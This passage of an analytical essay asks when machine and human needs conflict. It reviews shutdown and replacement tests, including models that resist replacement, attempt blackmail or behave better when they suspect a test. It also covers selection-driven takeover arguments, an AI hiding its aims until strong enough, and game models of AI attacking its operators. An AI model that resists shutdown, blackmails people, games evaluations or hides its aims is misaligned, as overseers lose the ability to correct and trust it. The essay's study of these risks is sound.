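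GPT-5.2-Chat was neither of the two systems, so it wasn't protecting its own operation. It argued for whichever side the prompt assigned. Changes to the prompt also had large effects. When the prompt told the model to accept replacement, the rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1% for one version of Qwen3-30B and from 33.2% to 3.2% for a version that reasons before answering.

Migliarini and colleagues also ran a version with real products. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude's results were better than its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have stopped running in both cases, so a wish to survive can't explain the difference. It may have preferred a successor with similar goals, as Bostrom's argument implies, or just favoured the company named in its prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including models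 with worse scores. The researchers suspect that this reflects too much deference as well as good judgement, but say they can't determine a model's motives from their measure.

A stable preference for continuing to operate is the least supported of the four explanations. The best evidence for it is the email test without a goal, and Gemini 3 Pro's 1% result when alone is among the best evidence against it. Unclear instructions and a drive to finish the task explain most of the shutdown results, while imitation is consistent with the behavior of the starving agents and the robot at its dock.

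Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's study, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 33.2%, but 19.7% when its prompt mentioned that this was an evaluation. A low rate in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, whichever of the four explanations is right.

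## Could selection make machines serve their own upkeep without any machine wanting it?

Researchers who run shutdown tests look for a motive inside a model that makes it resist. But machines could also come to look after themselves without one, if those that happened to do so lasted longer and people copied them more often.

Suppose a company runs its delivery robots on two versions of a charging program. One sends a robot to the dock at 20% charge and the other at 30%. Robots that charge earlier break down less often, and the company copies the program for new robots from old ones that still work. After several rounds of buying, nearly every robot charges early. No robot compared the two thresholds, and the company's staff may never have noticed the difference. Early charging spread because it had kept earlier robots working, whereas a robot that plans charges because it foresees how a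 flat battery would affect its deliveries.

Selection favours whatever leads to more copies, including habits that nobody would choose. If one version of the software requested new batteries twice as often as its robots needed them, those robots might last longer, and the habit would spread at the company's expense.

### How fast does a small advantage spread?

Suppose that 1% of the programs in a large population are a variant whose numbers grow 5% faster per generation than the rest. The ratio of variant to ordinary programs starts at 1 to 99 and rises by 5% each generation. The two are equal after *n* generations, where

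1.05ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94

After another 94 generations, the variant makes up 99% of the population. Reaching half the population takes about 470 years if a generation is the five years or so that operators keep a server, but less than two years if it is the week between software updates.

If a designer finds and removes 5% of the variant's copies each generation, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and the variant slowly declines. If the designer removes only 4%, the variant still spreads, but it takes about 577 generations to reach half the population. The designer can therefore miss most of the copies and still keep the variant from spreading.

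But the designer has to be able to recognise the variant, since removing 5% of all programs at random would not slow its spread. Suppose the designer's test misses one in a thousand of the variant's copies, and their descendants inherit the trait that lets them pass. These copies start as one in 100,000 of the population and make up half of it after about 236 generations. The test delays the variant's spread, but the designer has to improve the test before then.

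### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, thinks that selection would eventually lead any self-sufficient machinery to destroy life on Earth. Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry mentors, sets out this theory of *substrate-needs convergence* in *The Control Problem*. Ellen presents it as the complement of instrumental convergence. A machine with a goal may plan to acquire more hardware because hardware would help, but Landry and Ellen's process needs no plan. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, divides the argument into eight premises and a conclusion, which come down to five steps:

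1. Some future machinery keeps itself going without people. Its parts wear out, so it has to run the mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly lines that replace them. A fully automated economy would count, even with no single AI in charge.
2. The parts vary. The machinery learns new code from its surroundings, builds altered hardware and connects old parts in new ways, so it doesn't stay as its designers left it.
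3. No controller can track everything the parts do. Sensors miss things, models leave things out, and corrections arrive late.
4. Some of the untracked effects help the parts that cause them to last or multiply. Those parts become more common, whatever goal the machinery started with.
5. The conditions that sustain the parts are bad for living things. Chip factories use temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, and finished hardware tolerates much that people can't. The effects build up until nothing can live on Earth.

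*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* explains the third step with two examples from physics. We can predict the pressure of a gas without following its atoms, because their movements average out. But when three bodies orbit one another, even a tiny error in measuring them can grow until we can no longer predict their paths. If the world behaves more like the three bodies than the gas, a side effect too small to notice could become a large one.

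For the fourth step, Ellen uses the analogy of *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, even though rats are far more capable than the parasite. A cat then eats the rat, and the parasite reaches its next host. Ellen points out that the analogy is flawed because the parasite harms the rat, while an altered part that helps the machinery replicate does the machinery no harm, so selection wouldn't favor resisting it. The safety checks that people built in would be the burden instead, and selection would tend to remove them.

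Landry and Ellen claim that such machinery would, in Ellen's words, "necessarily converge on causing the extinction of all humans". According to the short introduction *Substrate Needs Convergence*, nobody could build a version compatible with life even in principle, so the only safe course is not to build any. Ellen also reports Landry's estimate that extinction would take less than 500 years, because machines can make new parts in days or months and reuse existing code. Ellen gives no calculation for this figure, which would depend on the size of the advantage and the length of a generation. Nobody can measure either yet because the machinery doesn't exist.

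*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* claims only that the argument is plausible and leaves out the proof. When a reader asked to see the proof, a defender of the theory replied that there was no point in presenting the formal reasoning until people understood the overall argument. Outsiders therefore can't check the claim of necessity, though this may be a sensible way to teach an unfamiliar idea.

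### Could intelligence outpace selection?

One critic who debated Ellen online accepted that the needs of hardware create a real pressure but saw no proof that a mind must give in to it. He argued that this depends on the mind and its environment, citing India, where the Hindu majority has long refused to eat cows although it could. Ellen replied that cows need almost the same environment as people and that people benefit from keeping them, but that neither would be true of machines keeping people. Restraint would also have to be almost universal, since any group of machines that abandoned it could keep growing.

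Ellen is right that the cow example is a poor match, but that doesn't show that extinction is necessary. To show that, Ellen has to rule out every way of resisting the pressure.

Another critic, in the discussion of *The Control Problem*, expected an AI that shared human values to notice the danger and prevent it. The critic thought such an AI could use error-correcting codes, which add extra digits so that a computer can detect and repair accidental changes, to keep its program intact until the end of the universe. Defenders of the theory grant that these codes work well for individual bits, where a 1 that has turned into a 0 is plainly an error. It is much harder to say what counts as an error in something a system has just learned, because nobody wrote down the right answer beforehand. Ellen adds that a check removes the faults it can detect and leaves the others to spread, as the designer's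 test did in the calculation.

This is the best reply in the debate, because a machine that never changed couldn't learn. But a machine could learn a lot without changing its safety checks, much as a company can retrain its staff without rewriting its accounting rules. Ellen answers that the checks would have to change too, or they couldn't interpret the new parts. Something could then go wrong with each upgrade, but the new checks could also catch what the old ones missed.

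In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a reader doubted that small errors have to build up into a disaster, since people run some complicated systems with very few failures by adding backups and staying well below the limits of what they can manage. A defender of the theory replied with the Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight, despite inspections, regulations and two earlier disasters that should have made everyone more careful. The case shows that careful control can fail, but it isn't an example of selection, because losing a door doesn't make an airliner design more common. Buyers and regulators push the other way. For Landry and Ellen to be right, the faults that escape notice would also have to help the faulty parts multiply.

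Another reader suggested that an AI that cared about people would work out where selection was leading and shut itself down. A defender answered that the AI might not keep caring for long enough, or might prefer to pursue other goals. That is possible, but if people can foresee the danger, a more capable machine presumably can too, and on Landry's estimate it might have centuries to act.

Machines could also leave Earth, since the rest of the solar system has plenty of energy and raw material. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answered a similar suggestion by arguing that a planning agent would want Earth's resources as well. Ellen's answer doesn't depend on what any agent wants. Ellen compares expecting the machinery to leave to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. A population of parts doesn't decide to leave, and any parts that stayed would keep multiplying.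 *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* develops this into a claim that a barrier between machines and living things would have to be perfect forever, because a single gap could let through something that copies itself.

But the barrier has to be perfect only if people on the living side can't control what gets through. Sometimes they can, as when conservationists have cleared invasive rats from whole islands. This reply therefore assumes the theory's claim about the limits of control.

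### How much control is enough?

Several people in these discussions, including defenders of the theory, agree that the argument depends on the premise that keeping the machinery to its original goals requires more control than any system can have. Ellen argues convincingly that control is always incomplete, but incomplete control is often enough. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without tracking individual air molecules, and the designer in the calculation held back the variant by removing one copy in twenty.

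To keep Earth habitable, a controller would have to monitor the things life depends on, such as temperature, air and water, and stop machinery that threatened them. It would not have to track every effect of every part. Ellen accepts that a controller could measure temperature and pressure, but thinks countless other conditions would escape it. Some might, at least for a while, but a change large enough to kill everybody would be hard to miss. The controller might still notice it too late to reverse it.

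Ellen also argues that control gets harder as machinery grows, because the number of possible interactions rises much faster than the number of parts. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* compares the problem to cancer, in which a few cells escape the immune system and multiply until they kill the body. Elephants and whales have far more cells that could start a tumour than people do, yet they don't get correspondingly more cancer, so larger bodies can have better control. But large animals evolved their defences over many generations in which those that died young left fewer offspring. A single planet-wide system would have no such history, so its designers would have to provide the defences.

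Researchers could test the premise on a small scale by growing a population of programs that copy and modify themselves, with a checker that removes any program using more computing power than its task requires. The premise would look stronger if programs that use too much became more common as the population grew, even when the checker's share of the computing power increased. It would look weaker if a checker with a small, fixed share kept those programs rare at every population size. In highly automated factories, inspectors could record how often an unplanned change spreads because it keeps equipment running, and how many such changes they catch before damage occurs. So far, Landry and Ellen's case rests on general limits to control and on analogies, not on measurements like these.

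### When firms and governments do the selecting

Selection can act on machines that still need people to run them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies it to AI systems that firms, governments and ordinary users choose among. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three, since developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and abandon those that don't sell.

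Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He means that they will behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that people understand less well. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense too, although the employer may have bought it for that purpose. The definition is so broad that selection could favour "selfish" AI without favouring AI that resists its operators.

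Hendrycks also argues that selection favours self-preservation. Suppose a company has two AI systems, one that staff can easily switch off and one so involved in daily operations that switching it off would cause chaos. The company is more likely to switch off the first, so the second is more likely to survive. Hendrycks writes that an AI that doesn't preserve itself is less likely to spread "by definition". That isn't right, because how long a machine lasts doesn't determine how many copies people make of its design. Poppies die every year and are still common. If buyers prefer delivery robots with a large stop button, that design will spread even though each robot is easier to stop.

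One of his own examples, Microsoft's browser Internet Explorer, supports the same conclusion. Users couldn't remove it and needed it for certain websites, but it still lost out to Google's Chrome after it became slow and unreliable. Microsoft released its last version in 2022. Being hard to remove can delay a product's decline, but it didn't save this one once people had come to dislike it.

Buyers are a weaker safeguard when they can't see the harm or when it falls on somebody else. Hendrycks describes how Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. A driver could be happy with such a car while other people breathed the fumes. Hendrycks expects something similar with AI agents. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it may earn more for the firm that uses it.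 Other firms would then copy it or lose business to those that did.

Governments can face even stronger pressure. In Hendrycks's hypothetical war, leaders believe they will certainly lose unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, and that doing so carries a 10% chance of losing control of the weapons. They might accept that risk, although neither side wants machines that people can't control.

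Hendrycks doesn't think this is inevitable. He proposes better training objectives, a built-in "conscience" that blocks harmful actions, automated inspection, regulation, and groups of AI systems that restrain selfish ones. In the calculation, such measures remove copies of the harmful variant or take away its advantage. A fine for lawbreaking, for example, works if it costs a firm more on average than the lawbreaking earns. But Hendrycks warns that capable agents may learn to behave well only while someone is checking, so inspectors would face the same difficulty as the designer whose test missed one copy in a thousand.

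### An economy that stops serving people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch is more concerned with the economy AI systems work in than with which systems survive. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. In some, automated companies trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

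Critch calls the competitive pressure to produce that drives this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that continues much as before when different people or machines take over the roles in it. If one company slows down to protect people's interests, a rival takes its customers. Replacing that company's managers, or its AI, with more considerate ones wouldn't help much unless its rivals changed too.

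Human choices play a different part in each of these accounts. In Hendrycks's account, buyers and governments keep choosing AI systems, often under pressure or without seeing the harm. In Critch's production web, people's choices matter less and less, because a company that sells only to other automated companies doesn't have to please human customers. In Landry and Ellen's account, human buyers are needed only at the start, when corporations replace workers with cheaper machines. Once the machinery can make its own parts, it can spread without anybody buying it.

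The production web would have no commercial reason to look after farmland or clean air, which its machines don't need. An objection raised in the discussion of Critch's stories is that the web's companies would still have owners. If a company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, the company could automate everything, join the web and compete as hard as any other, and it isn't clear at what point it would start to use its resources against them. The shareholders would have it spend some of its profits on the food they needed.

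This is a good answer for people who own shares, provided that they really control the companies and that competition leaves some profit to spend. It is a weaker answer for someone whose only income was a wage. If automated companies no longer needed that person's labour, the companies could obey their owners perfectly and still sell that person nothing.

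## When would machine needs and human needs conflict, and when would they coincide?

A household and a delivery robot can share a power line for years without trouble. Both need electricity, but that alone gives neither a reason to interfere with the other. Human and machine needs conflict only when a resource is too scarce for both, when surroundings that suit machines harm people, or when a person wants to switch off a machine that has a reason to stay on.

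If a village generator produces 10 kilowatts, the houses use 7 and a robot depot uses 2, there is enough power for both. If the depot's use rises to 5, the village is 2 kilowatts short and somebody goes without. Each robot needs as much charge as before, and one left in a cupboard would have the same need without taking power from anyone. The conflict arises because total demand now exceeds supply and a person or program keeps plugging the robots in.

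Machines and people can also tolerate different surroundings without conflict. Microsoft's undersea servers ran in nitrogen that would kill a person, but they harmed nobody because the capsule was sealed. Different tolerances lead to conflict only if machines and people share the same air, water or land, and someone or something has both the means and a reason to change it.

An off switch creates conflict only if the machine has a reason to stay on and some idea of what the switch does. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, some models often resorted to blackmail when an executive planned to replace them, but never in control runs without that threat. The hardware needed just as much electricity in the control runs, so the need for power alone doesn't explain the difference.

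More supply can end a shortage, and a sealed room can keep nitrogen away from people, but neither resolves a conflict between an operator and a machine over whether the machine should be running at all.

### How much is enough?

Suppose the village buys a second generator, bringing its supply to 20 kilowatts. If the depot's robots have a fixed round of parcels, they still use 5 kilowatts, and 8 are left over. If their goal is to make as many deliveries as possible, they can use those 8 as well, and then the output of a third generator. Upkeep takes a limited amount of power, so a shortage caused by upkeep ends once supply catches up, but a shortage caused by an open-ended goal can return however much the village builds.

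A thousand robots with modest needs can use as much power as one machine with an open-ended goal. If the owner keeps buying robots for as long as each one earns more than it costs, the village can run short of power even though no robot needs more than its daily charge.

### Stocking up for a power cut

Even a machine with a limited need may take more than it uses if it can't rely on its supply. Suppose a storm is about to cut off a delivery robot's power. After each day without power, there is an even chance that the power returns the next morning. If the robot's reserve runs out before then, it loses work worth 100 deliveries. Storing enough charge for one extra day takes as much time as making one delivery.

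The first day's reserve halves the chance of running out, so it is worth 50 deliveries. The second is worth 25, the sixth about 1.6 and the seventh about 0.8, so the robot should store six days' charge. If better repair crews restored the power nine mornings out of ten, it should store only two days' charge. If the supply never failed, it should store none. The robot uses the same amount of electricity each day in all three cases.

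The robot stops at six days' charge because it has more valuable uses for its time. If its only goal were to stay on, and adding batteries used up nothing it valued, it would have a reason to store even a twentieth day's charge, which lowers the risk from about one in 500,000 to one in a million. A designer who makes survival a machine's only goal therefore turns a limited need into an open-ended one.

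A machine's stockpile can help or hurt people, depending on when the machine builds it. A robot that charges its spare batteries on nights when demand is low won't have to compete with people for power during a storm. If it waits until just before the storm, it competes with everyone else who is stocking up. Shoppers emptied the shelves of toilet paper in 2020 by stocking up at the same time, even though people overall used about as much as before.

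Operators can also make a robot's power supply uncertain. If they cut the power whenever it displeases them, a robot that plans ahead has the same reason to hide batteries as before a storm. Promising it a secure supply weakens that reason, but the promise has to be believable, and it takes away one of the operators' means of control. They could instead promise to protect the robot from faults and storms while keeping the right to switch it off. That would remove most of the reason to stockpile, but only if the robot accepts being switched off.

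### How much heat can Earth take?

An endless supply of cheap electricity would still leave a limit, because nearly all the electricity that machines use turns into heat. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts (TW) of sunlight, and 1% of that is 1,200 TW. Data centres now average about 0.055 TW, so the number of doublings it would take them to reach 1% is

log₂(1,200 / 0.055) ≈ 14.4

Spread over the planet's surface, 1,200 TW comes to about 2.4 watts per square metre. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps roughly 2 watts per square metre. The machines' heat would therefore be comparable to present greenhouse warming and would add to it.

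Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025. At that rate, 14.4 doublings would take about 64 years, while at 3% a year they would take about 340. The present share matters much less than the growth rate in judging whether machines will crowd people out. If data centres used only a tenth of the electricity they use now, growth of 17% a year would bring them to the same level just 15 years later. Similarly, chips that did the same work with half the power would delay reaching that level by a little over four years if demand for computing kept growing.

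The figure of 64 years is not a forecast, because growth would probably slow as electricity became more expensive. If growth did continue at that rate, data centres would use more electricity than the world generates today after about 27 years, and people would be fighting over power stations long before they noticed the heat.

The source of the power also matters. Nuclear and fossil power add heat that would not otherwise have reached the surface, whereas much of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway. But machines that ran on solar power would compete with people for farmland. A square metre of land receives roughly 185 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night and the whole world (more than Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumed), and a panel might turn a fifth of that into electricity. Producing 1,200 TW would therefore take about 32 million square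 kilometres of panels, more than a fifth of all the land on Earth.

### Would machines want a cool planet?

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, thought that heat would give machines and people a shared interest in keeping Earth cool. The hypothesis is that living things and their surroundings form one system that keeps Earth fit for life. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, in the London Review of Books, describes Daisyworld, a simulation that Lovelock devised with the scientist Andrew Watson in 1983 to illustrate the hypothesis. Black daisies absorb sunlight and thrive while the simulated planet is cold. As its sun grows hotter, white daisies, which reflect sunlight, take over and cool the planet without any daisy intending to control the climate.

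Lovelock's book *Novacene* (2019) applies this to cyborgs, his name for beings made entirely of engineered materials that he expects to develop from AI. In the extract in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), he claims that organic and electronic life on Earth have almost the same upper temperature limit, close to 50°C. Electronics could in theory stand perhaps 200°C, but he thinks that above 50°C a planet with oceans becomes too corrosive for anything to last. The Sun is slowly getting hotter, and plants and ocean life hold the temperature down by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Cyborgs would therefore need organic life to keep the planet cool, and would be "obliged to join us" in protecting it. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he concludes that because "Gaia will keep the peace", people and machines won't go to war.

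A limit of 50°C is too low for organic life in general and far too high for people. *The Limits of Organic Life in Planetary Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) reports microbes that grow at up to 121°C, whereas people eventually overheat at 35°C in saturated air, even at rest. A planet that averaged 40°C would pass Lovelock's test for machines, but people could not live on much of it. Machines and people share an interest in avoiding a runaway greenhouse effect, but there is a wide range of temperatures at which machines could operate well and people would die.

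Machines also lack the feedback that makes Daisyworld work. Black daisies can't escape the heat, so they die back and the planet cools, whereas a data centre can turn up its cooling, which uses more electricity and releases more heat outdoors. The danger from the Sun is also too remote for a machine with a twenty-year job to have any reason to prepare for it. Lovelock himself gives organic life several hundred million years, barring a catastrophe, and remarks that this might seem like infinity to a being that thinks thousands of times faster than we do.

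Even if machines wanted to use living things to cool the planet, they might not want us. The reviewer in the London Review of Books doubts that people are needed for controlling the climate, and wonders whether the cyborgs might keep us around out of nostalgia. Forests and plankton remove carbon dioxide from the air, while people are currently adding it. By Lovelock's argument, a machine would therefore have a better reason to protect the Amazon than Brazil's cities.

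The idea that Gaia's regulation of the climate would keep humans and machines at peace also depends on a strong version of the Gaia hypothesis, in which any planet with life regulates its own climate. Watson later moved away from that claim. He suggested that complex life would never have evolved here if the climate hadn't been stable, so its past stability shows little about whether it will stay stable. If he is right, nothing guarantees that a planet shared with machines would stay cool enough for people.

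Lovelock expects humans and cyborgs to cooperate in the short term, but he recognizes that cyborgs might wonder why they should stay on Earth, where oxygen is "a nuisance" and there is too much water. They might move to Mars. If they all left and got what they needed from elsewhere, they would no longer compete for Earth's land and electricity, but they would also lose their interest in keeping Earth cool. If they stayed and regulated Earth to suit themselves, he thinks organic life would probably die out eventually. His argument is therefore a reason to expect peace as long as machines need the living world and have no substitute for it.

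### Can a deal last?

Lovelock found negotiation between people and cyborgs almost impossible to imagine, because cyborgs would see us much as we see plants. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, can imagine a deal but don't expect it to last. They consider an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself, which might come from its training, from its other goals or from people who gave it that goal deliberately. To ensure nobody switched it off, the AI would first have to stop depending on people and then make sure they could never disable it, in the extreme case by killing everyone.

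An AI that still needed human workers could increase its power by paying people, influencing leaders or breaking into critical infrastructure. If it were weaker than people, it would do best to hide its aims and behave well until it was strong enough. If people planned to replace it, it could act sooner, even with a poor chance of success, because waiting would mean certain failure.

Bengio and colleagues accept that people might make a useful bargain with an AI that was too weak to overpower them. They compare this to two countries with nuclear weapons, which keep the peace because each knows that attacking could lead to its own destruction. If one side finds a way to destroy the other with near certainty, it loses that reason to keep the peace. They also note that predators would starve if they ate all their prey, but think invasive species are a better comparison, because developers are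 designing AI to do the things people do now.

Suppose a machine cares only about surviving the next ten years. If it keeps the peace, it has a 90% chance of surviving, because its operators might replace it. If it fights and loses, they will destroy it. It should then attack only if its chance of winning is above 90%. If people could convince it that it had a 99% chance of surviving in peace, it would need to be more than 99% sure of winning. People can therefore make a deal last longer by treating the machine predictably, as well as by staying strong enough to make it doubt it would win. This stops working once the machine is practically certain to win, which is the case that worries Bengio and colleagues most.

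The calculation also depends on survival being the machine's only goal. A machine that needs to stay on to achieve some other goal doesn't have reason to remove every threat, because it has to weigh each threat against that goal. A delivery robot, for example, can't make deliveries if it kills its customers. People are essential to some goals but may only be an obstacle to others, such as proving theorems.

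Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by building a "Scientist AI" instead of such agents. It would explain the world and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals. It would still need chips and cooling, but if the design worked as intended, it would have no reason to try to keep them.

### Rights that give machines something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider what people could do if capable, misaligned AI systems arrive anyway. They think the law makes conflict more likely because it treats an AI as its owner's property. A company has good reason to replace a system that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%, and a system that foresees this has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the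 other alone. For people, "attacking" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | 3,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for people. The result is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both attack and each gets 1,000, though each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be switched off.

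The obvious remedy is a right not to be shut down, and Salib and Goldstein show that it can work. Suppose the law protects the AI from the worst treatment but still lets people make it work for them. The AI now gets 1,500 if it obeys and 1,000 if it fights, while people get 3,500 under this arrangement and 3,000 if they leave the AI alone. Both sides then have a reason to keep to the arrangement.

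But the right keeps the peace only for some payoffs. The AI has to get more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both sides. It is also hard to trust that the right would last. Everything it gives the AI comes out of people's share, so people would always be tempted to take it back, especially if they expected the AI to grow stronger and wanted to act while they still could.

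Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for basic wrongs, which corporations already have. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue, but the two sides could make billions of small bargains. For example, people might give an AI computing power to use for its own ends in return for a cancer treatment. Both sides would gain, since each values what it gets more than what it gives up, and an attack would destroy all the future gains. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

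Suppose trade adds 100 units a year to each side's 3,000. After 20 years, peace becomes worth more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. A machine with a long-term goal has more reason to maintain and protect itself, as the delivery robot's calculations showed, but it would also lose more years of trade by attacking. A machine has more reason to attack if it is impatient or about to be replaced.

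A machine could also trade for 20 years and then attack once it was sure of winning. To prevent that, future trade must always be worth more to the machine than what it could seize. Salib and Goldstein disagree with Bengio and colleagues mainly about how long people would have anything to offer. They agree about very weak and very powerful systems. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to "moderately powerful" systems, for which an all-out fight would be risky, and accept that an AI able to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from us. Bengio and colleagues accept that weaker systems might bargain.

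Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to keep gaining from human labor for a long time, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either do research worth $1,000 or inspect ten electricity substations, while a person can inspect one substation and do no useful research. The AI is better at both jobs, but each inspection takes time it could use to do $100 worth of research, so it gains by paying a person less than $100 to do the inspection.

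This shows that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, but not that the person can live on the wage. If somebody can build another machine that inspects substations for $1 each, nobody will pay a person more than $1. And if an AI could take the land and energy that support the person and use them to run many more machines, it might gain more that way than by trading. Comparative advantage only compares trading with leaving each other alone, so it doesn't account for robbery. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the danger of a fight makes robbery unattractive, so people would still have to be able to fight back.

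They also rely on courts, and expect police, judges and even soldiers to enforce the law by default. That seems reasonable if an AI is no stronger than a large company, but it is less reassuring if the AI could defeat the government whose courts it was supposed to obey.

Where their proposal works, it prevents violence but not competition. A machine that could buy its own electricity on a long contract would have less reason to hoard batteries or resist its operators. But it would still compete with a hospital for the same power, and if it earned more, it could outbid the hospital.

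### If the machine can feel

The argument so far does not depend on whether the machine feels anything. Salib and Goldstein count this as a strength of their approach, because we can observe what an AI does but not whether it is conscious. But if a machine can suffer, it has an interest in its own welfare, and the question is then what people and machines are each owed, as well as whether people are safe.

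Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain why a fair division of resources might leave people with very little. They consider machines that are conscious and matter morally at least as much as people do. Some could be *super-beneficiaries*, which get far more well-being from the same resources than any human can. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, then in a shortage that energy would support 120 times as much life. A digital mind on fast hardware might also experience thousands of years in one calendar year. And its designers wouldn't have to copy the human balance of pleasure and pain, which evolved to spread our genes rather than to make us happy.

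The problem gets harder as digital minds multiply, and software can copy itself as fast as someone can supply the hardware. Suppose a town of 1,000 people shares out $20 million a year as a basic income, or $20,000 each. If 99,000 digital minds move in with an equal claim, everyone gets $200. That might be plenty for a program, but the people would starve. Dividing the money according to how much good it does would be even worse for people, because a sum that buys one person a day of life might buy a digital mind a year. If each digital mind also had a vote, the newcomers would control how the money was divided.

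*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the term *super-beneficiary* covers two different situations. In the first, one very happy machine might have a stronger claim than any person. In the second, a million ordinary machines might together outweigh a person, although none has a stronger claim alone. The distinction matters to anyone who doubts that we should add up small benefits to many individuals and weigh the total against one person's life. But the town's basic income still runs out, even if every claim is equal.

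On a simple utilitarian view, which aims at the greatest total well-being, people ought to give everything to super-beneficiaries once people are no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom note that many other moral views reject this, and they recommend a compromise. In their example, super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and people get 0.01%. For a utilitarian, this is 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it might also be more than 90% as good for people as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer that 0.01% would be a fortune.

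If people and machines all stayed on Earth, people's share of the energy would be small. Using 1,200 terawatts would warm the planet as much as greenhouse gases do now, and people would get only 0.12 terawatts of that, or about 15 watts each, which is less than the 100 watts a human body uses. The compromise therefore depends on machines drawing most of their energy from beyond Earth. A split that sounds much less generous, with people keeping most of one planet, might serve both sides better.

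People would also have to keep their share permanently, even if digital minds were more numerous and more capable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold this arrangement. They worry about whether that would be fair to those minds, and test it by asking what we would accept among people. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births or require parents to put up money for each child's needs, so similar limits on copying digital minds would not be prejudice. But many of us would object to genetically engineering children to be content with a smaller share, and it is hard to see why doing the same to a digital mind would be better.

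Designers could also avoid much of the conflict by choosing what a machine wants. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind's preferences could be trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, such a mind would do very well without taking anything from anyone. A machine that suffered whenever its battery fell below full would need constant charging, and its designers would be responsible for that need.

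Trade offers less protection against poverty than against violence. Legal rights help a machine that has something to sell, but an outdated model that nobody wants to hire could own property and still be unable to pay for its electricity, like a worker whose job has been automated. Shulman and Bostrom say that basing each side's share on its bargaining power comes close to "might makes right" and leaves out those who can't bargain. At present, that group would include most conceivable sentient machines, and it may one day include humans if Bengio and colleagues are right.

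### Conditions for each outcome

The table assumes that the machine has an interest of some kind, except in the first row under "Unrelated".

| Outcome | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Coincide | The machine needs parts or repairs that only people can provide | It has a reason to keep those people able to work, though not to make them happy |
| Coincide | The same flood, blackout or extreme heat threatens both | Both gain from preventing it, until one of them can escape or adapt |
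| Coincide | Future trade is worth more to each side than anything it could seize | Both gain from peace, even if they bid against each other for electricity |
| Compete | A bounded need meets a short supply | More supply ends the rivalry |
| Compete | The supply is unreliable | The machine has a reason to stockpile, which hurts others most during a shortage |
| Compete | The machine's goal is open-ended, or the number of machines keeps growing | More supply only postpones the rivalry, and on Earth heat or land eventually limits it |
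| Compete | Machines work better in conditions that harm people, and can change shared air, water or land | People are in danger unless the machines' goals or human control prevent the change |
| Compete | Operators want to switch off a machine whose goal requires it to stay on | The machine has a reason to resist, unless its goal gives enough weight to their decision |
| Compete | Sentient machines need resources that people also need | Both have moral claims, even if the machines never resist |
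| Unrelated | The machine needs power but pursues nothing and feels nothing | Any dispute is between the people who own it and their neighbours |
| Unrelated | The machine has a bounded need, a secure supply and separate surroundings, and accepts being switched off | Neither side gains by interfering with the other |
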